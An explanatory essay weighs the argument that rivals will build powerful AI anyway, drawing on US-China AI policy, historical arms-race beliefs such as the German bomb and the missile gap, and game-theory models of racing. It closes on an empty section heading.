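# Would rivals build powerful AI anyway? Racing between states and companies

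## What it means to say that rivals will build it anyway

"Rivals will build it anyway" is a common objection to limits on artificial intelligence. The argument is that a country or company that holds back gives up its advantage and prevents nothing, because its competitors will build the same systems. American officials made this point repeatedly in September 2026, the month in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked AI companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). President Trump told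 reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

Remarks like these combine several claims. Some are about what China wants, and others are about what it can do or how it would respond to an American slowdown. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another.

### The basic terms

In an AI race, each side speeds up AI development mainly because it fears that another will be first to reach a goal, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the exact threshold varies. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets a high one, requiring AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.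 A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Developers of such models need compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply for developing and running AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the United States and China, treats compute as the most important ingredient, without which talent, data and good algorithms are of little use. This is the reason for the interest in export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting chips, chipmaking tools or computing power to foreign buyers.

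A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. If a Chinese company matches in March what an American company could do the previous September, the American lead is six months. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the actual American lead at several months or more, and said such estimates are uncertain.

### Five propositions

Suppose that a country with a lead is considering a restriction on frontier models. To get from "rivals will build it anyway" to "so we must not restrict", a speaker has to establish five things:

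1. Motive: the rival wants to build AI as powerful as the systems that the restriction would stop or delay.
2. Means: the rival has, or can get, the compute, talent and money to do it.
3. Independence: the rival's pace does not depend on whether the leader holds back.
4. Cost: the restriction would use up a part of the lead that matters.
5. Stakes: losing that part of the lead would be very bad, and worse than the harm that the restriction would prevent.

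The argument that rivals will build it anyway rests on several assumptions, and it fails if any one of them is false. A rival with no motive to build powerful AI will not take the leader's place. A rival that has the motive but too few chips may arrive years later, and the restriction was meant to gain that time. If the rival slows down when the leader does, the gap between them stays about the same. A rule that takes two weeks off a lead of eight months hardly changes the race. And if losing months brings only a modest disadvantage in trade or prestige, a government can reasonably accept the delay to avoid an accident.

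The argument needs all five propositions to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure is probably higher, because the propositions are related. A state that badly wants powerful AI will spend heavily to acquire the means, and is less likely to wait for others. A security official may also reasonably think that a one in three chance of disaster is enough to act on, but the official then has to treat the dangers of going fast in the same way, since they are uncertain too.

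Much also depends on the restriction, and Johnson's remarks on this are hard to reconcile. On CNN on 13 September he said that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers, though he ruled out a moratorium and said that companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down. A moratorium stops the leader's progress, whereas an audit may delay it by weeks, or not at all if it runs alongside development. Johnson added that companies that want to slow down should do so. This conflicts with his other remarks, because a voluntary slowdown of six months reduces the lead as much as a compulsory one, unless one trusts companies to judge better than governments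 when the lead is large enough to allow it.

Even if all five propositions are true, they count only against unilateral restraint, in which one side slows down even if its rival carries on. Under mutual restraint, each side slows down on condition that the others do too, and can resume if they don't. The rival might refuse such a deal or cheat on it, but that is a separate objection and needs separate evidence. Johnson himself left some room for such a deal. He rejected a transnational agency for AI, but expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another". The same distinction applies to companies. An American lab may be right that its American competitor will build a system if it does not, but a law that binds both labs would address that concern.

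### Three kinds of rival

The word "anyway" carries the proposition about independence, and whether that proposition holds depends on the kind of rival.

A committed racer keeps building powerful AI whatever the leader does, because it has its own reasons to want it, such as economic growth or military strength. A reactive racer speeds up because the leader does, and without that threat it would spend less on frontier AI or take more care. A follower progresses by using the leader's advances. It studies published research, builds on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) or trains its own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. A follower may be as ambitious as a committed racer, but it has trouble getting far beyond what the leader has achieved.

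The three look much alike at any one moment, since all of them buy chips, hire researchers and announce plans to lead the world in AI. An observer can tell them apart only by how they respond when the leader changes course, and two such changes would be especially informative.

| Kind of rival | The leader slows down openly | The leader goes on but keeps its new models and methods secret |
|---|---|---|
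| Committed racer | Keeps its pace, draws level, then passes the leader | Keeps its pace |
| Reactive racer | Cuts or postpones its own effort | Speeds up if it suspects what is happening |
| Follower | Closes the gap, then stalls near the leader's level | Falls further behind |

Leaders seldom run such experiments, so we have to look for smaller versions of them. A jump in a rival's spending soon after an American announcement suggests a reactive racer, especially if the rival's officials give the announcement as their reason. Releases that trail the leader's by a steady interval, and that are delayed further when the leader cuts off access to its models, suggest a follower. A committed racer should have programmes that began before the leader's, and should sometimes reach a milestone first. Real rivals are mixtures of these types, and a government may be reactive while the companies under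 it are followers.

Bessent himself described something like a follower when he told Congress in September 2026 that Chinese firms distill from closed American models, as Revell reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). Anthropic likewise accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and of reaching near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. If this is right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese labs, at least where their progress depends on copying. But companies copy while it is easier than doing the work themselves. Anthropic cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that lets labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Labs that use this shortcut may well know how to build those pipelines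 if they have to.

Restraint works on a reactive racer only if that rival sees it and believes in it. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who say that American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop are both meant to contain China. A state newspaper chooses its experts, so this is thin evidence of what Chinese leaders think. But if they do read American proposals this way, a slowdown that Washington meant as reassurance might not reassure them.

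### The assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing to AGI before arguing against it. They define a country as racing when the aim of getting to AGI first drives most of its decisions about frontier AI. It avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They find four assumptions behind this policy. The first is that AGI is technically feasible soon. The second is that an actor who controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world requires democracies to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

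These assumptions cover motive and stakes well but leave out independence, and the paper's own numbers show why that matters. The paper first expresses the view of those who favour racing as a set of payoffs, of which only the order is meant to matter. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

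Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the payoffs. They reduce the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, among them loss of control over AI, preventive war and the breakdown of nuclear deterrence. They reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing is now no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, bringing 1 rather than 0.

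So on these numbers, if the rival's choice were fixed, racing would never do worse than holding back, and would do better if there were any chance that the rival was racing. Holding back is better only if it changes what the rival does. The numbers aren't meant to be taken literally, but if they were, holding back would be better when it cut the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, and the two choices would tie at exactly a third.

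The paper does not take a position on what a country should do against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, partly because its payoffs leave out the possibility that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. Its main answer is that no such opponent exists. A country that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary, and may bring about the contest it feared. The paper was written in 2025 and argues that no race to AGI was under way then, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Some of this has dated. Anthropic observed that by May 2026 Chinese labs seemed to be abandoning open release and keeping their best models to themselves. A government can also fear an opponent without being certain that it will race, so the paper's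 argument depends on how strongly one side's restraint would influence the other, which is an empirical question.

### What a lead is worth

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The argument is that AGI could give a country such an advantage by automating most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together could then speed up research and production enormously, and the country could turn its overwhelming economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

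Anthropic makes a strong case that losing a lead would be very bad, but it thinks the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a continuing contest instead. In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has tightened its export controls and obstructed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match them until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking units, and the democracies have no security advantage left.

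Anthropic fears that AI could let authoritarian governments surveil and repress people without the human enforcers they have always depended on. Armed forces could field a new capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. A close race would also tempt companies on both sides to do less safety testing, and make governments reluctant to require it.

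Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to hold back, and it offers its scenarios as illustrations. Still, the dangers are serious, and some of the repression is already happening, for example in Xinjiang. But Anthropic's case supports the conclusion "so we must not restrict" less than one might expect. The company recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, and the US government could do all of these while regulating American labs. The scenarios also imply that some months of lead matter more than others. If a lead of a few months brings no security advantage, a rule that cuts the lead from seven months to six would do little harm to security, while a rule that kept it from ever reaching a year would do a great deal.

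Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of ordinary size would become decisive. A country with very advanced AI might well overwhelm one that had only today's AI, but the runner-up will also be improving. In their illustration, domination might take AI at capability level 30 against a rival at level 15, and a one-level lead would not be enough. A follower has several ways to avoid falling that far behind. Catching up may cost less than pushing the frontier forward, in part because of distillation. A state can also steal a model. When the paper appeared, AI companies were generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means protection against the most capable state attackers. A state that believed it was about to lose for good might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Even a country that got far enough ahead would still have to manufacture drones and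 other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has progressed slowly.

The weak point in this reasoning is the pace of progress. With recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, the same lead in months can mean a much larger gap in capability. A six-month lead amounts to three levels of capability if each level takes two months to reach, and fifteen if each takes twelve days. Anthropic expects something like this, because more compute allows more experiments and so better algorithms, and frontier models increasingly help to build their successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That is a good reason to fear the race, but it does not show that the follower would catch up. To do so, the follower would probably have to steal the leader's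 models as fast as they appeared and have enough compute to run and improve them.

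## How earlier claims that a rival was racing turned out

Governments have believed before that a rival was racing them to a new technology. In several cases, archives and defectors have since revealed what the rival was doing. The best-known cases come from the Second World War and the Cold War, and the belief was more accurate in some than in others.

### The German atomic bomb

Fear of a Nazi atomic bomb led scientists in Britain and the United States to press for an Allied one. The fear peaked in mid-1942, as the Americans moved from research to production. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). He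 assumed that German physicists knew what his own colleagues knew. He was sincere, but the assumption also helped him argue for the faster programme he wanted.

That same month, Germany gave up the idea of building a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in its nuclear research, voiced his doubts at a meeting with the armaments minister Albert Speer and military officials, as the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts. Work on reactors continued on a small scale. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put the whole wartime budget at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost 2 billion dollars, and one of its uranium plants used nearly 8 million dollars' worth of electricity. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that a German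 bomb programme never started. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German physicists did try, in that they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Both sides agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

The fear was still reasonable in 1942. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. Even a small chance that Hitler would get such a weapon first was a strong reason to build one.

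It is harder to defend how long the belief lasted. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this while any real doubt remained. He assumed a full German effort "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", as the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him. Hardly any evidence can meet this standard before the enemy surrenders, because failing to find a secret project never proves that there isn't one. In November 1944 the scientific head of the Allied mission sent to investigate concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American laboratory at Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to work on the bomb. The others stayed, and in August 1945 the United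 States used the bomb against Japan.

The Allies never tried holding back, so this case tells us nothing about how Germany would have responded.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of internal papers, traces how the official estimates changed. The figures for each service come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

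| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence agencies jointly | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers at that time |

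Even the last figure was too high. According to a later estimate in the State Department archive, the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft note that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat was so serious and military planners needed figures. To fill the gap, the analysts considered how many missiles the Soviets could build and how much the Soviets would value them. They also reasoned, correctly, that not seeing missile sites did not prove there were none. Soviet leaders made estimating harder by boasting about their missiles.

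In September 1961, the agencies judged that the Soviets had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and to hurry a better type into service (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. So the Soviet Union was developing missiles quickly and had the means to build many more, but the Americans were wrong about how fast it was building missiles that could reach the United States.

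The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large American missile force, made the highest estimates and dissented from the correction. It still put Soviet strength at about 50 launchers in mid-1961. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary that year, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought its officers had misread the data but had not meant to mislead anyone.

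By 1967 the United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). Much of this expansion came after the agencies had corrected their figures, so the missile gap was not the only cause. McNamara said that security required planning for "a worst plausible case", but he conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

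### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then debated in secret whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort to build one. It thought such an effort would probably succeed within five years, but that the weapon could become one of genocide. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two who signed, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke it.

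The committee also answered the objection that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. It argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that if they ever used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Supporters of the programme, led by the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviets would eventually succeed and argued that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. President Truman sided with them in early 1950.

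Americans who warned that the Soviet Union would pursue a hydrogen bomb were right about Soviet intentions. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined a study of whether such a bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The Soviet Union gave the project high priority at about the same time as the United States did. The Americans exploded their first true hydrogen device in November 1952, with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

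We can only guess what would have happened if the United States had held back, though this looks like a clear example of a rival that would have built the weapon anyway. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, the American laboratory set up to work on hydrogen bombs, considered the question carefully in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, but thought they would probably have taken until 1957 or 1958 to build a true hydrogen bomb. In fact, they learned from the American test of 1952 that a far better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked.

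In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have succeeded in November 1955. The United States, alarmed by the Soviet test in 1953, would have started a crash programme and succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would not have mattered much, because it usually takes years to build a large stock of weapons after a first test. In the meantime the United States could have relied on a very large atomic bomb, which it had ready in 1952. York also saw a small chance that a delay would have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, to agree not to build hydrogen bombs.

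Sakharov was less hopeful, writing in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity and carried on either way. This is good evidence that the Soviets wanted the bomb for their own reasons. It is also consistent with York's argument that they would have kept going but taken longer. York's dates are guesses, and he made them in defence of advice he thought sound.

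### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, which became the largest in history and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments did not learn how big the programme was until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.

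Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that rivals will build a technology anyway. The Soviets kept going after the Americans, who were in the lead, had stopped, and even after promising to stop themselves. However, they seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, they were racing against a programme that no longer existed. The convention had no inspections. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, and would have made it much harder for the Soviets to cheat.

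The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. Keeping the American programme would probably not have made the Soviet one smaller, and it would have created more chances for accidents and theft. So Nixon's decision can be right even though the Soviet Union did not follow it. The Soviet programme did, however, damage the case for agreements without verification.

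### Supersonic airliners

Rivals can also build a technology anyway and regret it. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to develop Concorde, an airliner designed to fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was soon working on the Tupolev Tu-144. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963. Supporters warned that without one, airlines would buy foreign aircraft and the United States would lose its lead in aviation. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, amid rising costs and worries about noise and damage to the atmosphere.

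The British, French and Soviets carried on with their supersonic airliners. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde was in service from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines operated it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them, and the two governments never recovered their development costs. American manufacturers continued to dominate the market for ordinary jets. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over its land, which made the foreign aircraft less attractive.

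The Americans' rivals had reasons to build a supersonic airliner and the ability to do it, and they continued after the Americans stopped, but what they gained was not worth having. AI is likely to be far more valuable than a fast airliner, and nobody expected Concorde to give France military dominance. The comparison is therefore strongest against arguments for racing that appeal only to prestige or to being first in a market.

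### The claim about AI since 2017

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans soon began citing Chinese ambitions as a reason to spend more on AI or to regulate it less. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the argument from then until 2026.

In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and said that his company could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. The magazine also reported that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. No such project has come to light. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

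Mark Zuckerberg used a version of the racing argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

The National Security Commission on AI, a government body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the claim more authority in 2021. It warned that the United States was unprepared, and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later helped to design the chip controls of October 2022.

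California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety. In 2024 a campaign website opposing the bill, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out large models instead of risky uses, so it is hard to say how much warnings about China affected his decision.

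By July 2025 the claim was official policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened by stating that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraged state laws on AI and promised faster government purchases of AI. OpenAI's submission to the plan had mentioned China more than 30 times. The company cited the need to beat China when it asked for more data centres and looser copyright rules on training data.

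Many of the people who claimed that a rival was racing stood to gain from the claim. Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned about China while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay on the need to beat China to AGI, then started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Some critics of the race also have ties to it. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the publication *Transformer*, has also funded research centres that influenced American chip controls, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

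People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the claim that there is a race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States can win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each recommendation suits the company that makes it. The claim supports both policies equally well, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

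None of this makes the claim false. Compton had an interest in a faster bomb programme, but his warning was reasonable when he made it. The Air Force was wrong about Soviet missiles, but it was honest if McNamara was right. A speaker who would say the same thing whether or not it was true gives us little evidence, so an intelligence report or a Chinese budget would be better evidence than a company's lobbying. The claim could also be wrong in 2017 and right ten years later. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they did not rule out that it would start (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

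### How a false belief can start a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Such talk could make cooperation harder, tempt developers to neglect safety, and start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might be self-fulfilling.

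Suppose two countries would both prefer to develop AI carefully, but neither wants to be left behind. The first comes to believe, wrongly, that the second is racing. It raises spending, drops some safety rules and tries to stop its rival from getting chips. The second country does not realize that the first is acting out of fear, sees a bid for dominance, and speeds up too. The first country now has real evidence that its rival is racing, and its officials think they were right all along.

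Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the response leaves both less safe. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that American talk of a race is creating one with China. A remark at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the Action Plan came out, gives at least a hint of this. According to *Transformer*, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

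Secrecy can prompt a rival to race, just as open threats can. During the Second World War, the Americans hid their nuclear research to stay ahead of Germany. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and guessed that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

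McNamara thought that much of the nuclear arms race came from each side reacting to the other. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy defence against missiles, the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to overcome it. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the theory as a "portentous tautology", according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). Part of the difficulty is that almost anything a state builds can look like a reaction to something its rival built earlier. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948 does not fit the theory very well, because it began before the United States had decided to build one. But the Soviets were still reacting to something, as Soviet intelligence had sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr in 1945 after press reports that much larger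 bombs were possible.

The argument also depends on when one makes it. Before the rival has reacted, a government can avoid the race by checking whether its fears are true. Once both sides are racing, discovering that the race began with a mistake does not help much, because each side now has good reason to fear the other. To end the race at that point, a country has to do something that its rival can see and that would be hard to fake, rather than just change how its officials talk.

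### How far the cases go

American analysts made similar mistakes about Germany in 1942 and about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. They knew roughly what the rival could do, assumed that it saw the same opportunity they did, and concluded that it was probably pursuing it. In both cases the rival had considered the costs and decided to wait or to spend the money on something else. Analysts would make a similar mistake today if they inferred from the size of China's technology industry, or from how much American companies want AGI, that the Chinese state must be racing to build it.

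However, a government can't correct for this just by discounting every alarm. Most American atomic scientists predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and it took them a little over four. Yet York recalled that nearly everyone in government was astonished when they succeeded. Western intelligence also missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than a decade.

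The United States gave up the technology in only two of the five cases, biological weapons and supersonic airliners. Its rivals carried on both times, which suggests that setting a good example may not be enough. The United States suffered little, because it had nuclear weapons in the first case and a thriving industry in ordinary jets in the second. Oppenheimer's committee was counting on a similar substitute when it proposed to answer hydrogen bombs with atomic bombs. It is much less clear whether a country that fell behind in frontier AI would have a comparable substitute.

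Five cases are too few to tell us how often claims of this kind are true. Two of the four weapons cases involved false alarms. Even if those four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of false alarms would run from about 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, because some cases are more memorable than others. Writers remember the missile gap because it was embarrassing and the Soviet biological weapons programme because it was shocking, but a government that correctly judges a rival's progress and responds in proportion rarely becomes a famous example. Three of the four cases also concern the same two countries during the Cold War, so they are not independent.

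A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns against mistaken races but accepts that some fears of a rival's progress are well founded. It recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about the rival's capabilities and intentions. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap by letting the Americans look for missile sites instead of inferring them. AI is easier to observe in some respects, since anyone can test a Chinese model once it is released and large data centres are visible from space. But outsiders cannot easily see what a lab is training, or what its government plans to do with the result.

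## Models of when racing is rational

Even a government that knew exactly what its rival was building would have to decide whether to race. Racing might stop the rival from winning, but it might also make a disaster more likely for both sides. Researchers study such choices with game theory, in which each player picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own. Researchers can use these models to find out which facts the decision depends on, but not to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because the results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure.

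### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works safely is the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

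In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team can decline to build, so the model assumes that rivals will build AI anyway, and the only open question is how carefully they will do it.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains εes/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, so it loses ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en).

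Armstrong and his co-authors made similar calculations for teams that know more. In the table, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its margin over the second-best team.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Cutoff for μ | Chance of disaster below the cutoff | Chance of disaster above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | μ/(en) | en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | en − e + 1 | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
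| Everyone's | Δ/e | e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It can choose a safety level of Δ/e, because the runner-up could beat it only by taking so much risk that winning would bring no benefit. Wherever a formula for safety gives more than 1, the winner is completely safe.

The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is half the range of capability. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

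| Enmity and number of teams | No one's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, five teams | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

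The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But if each team already knows its own capability, publishing everyone's can lower the risk, since a team may also discover that its rivals are far behind. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, publishing lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

The teams in this model have either accurate knowledge or none, so they never make a mistake like the missile gap. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a side that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which makes the race more dangerous than it would be if both knew the truth. Better intelligence should help a government that wrongly believes it is in a race, but it may do harm when the race is real and close.

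### A race between two states

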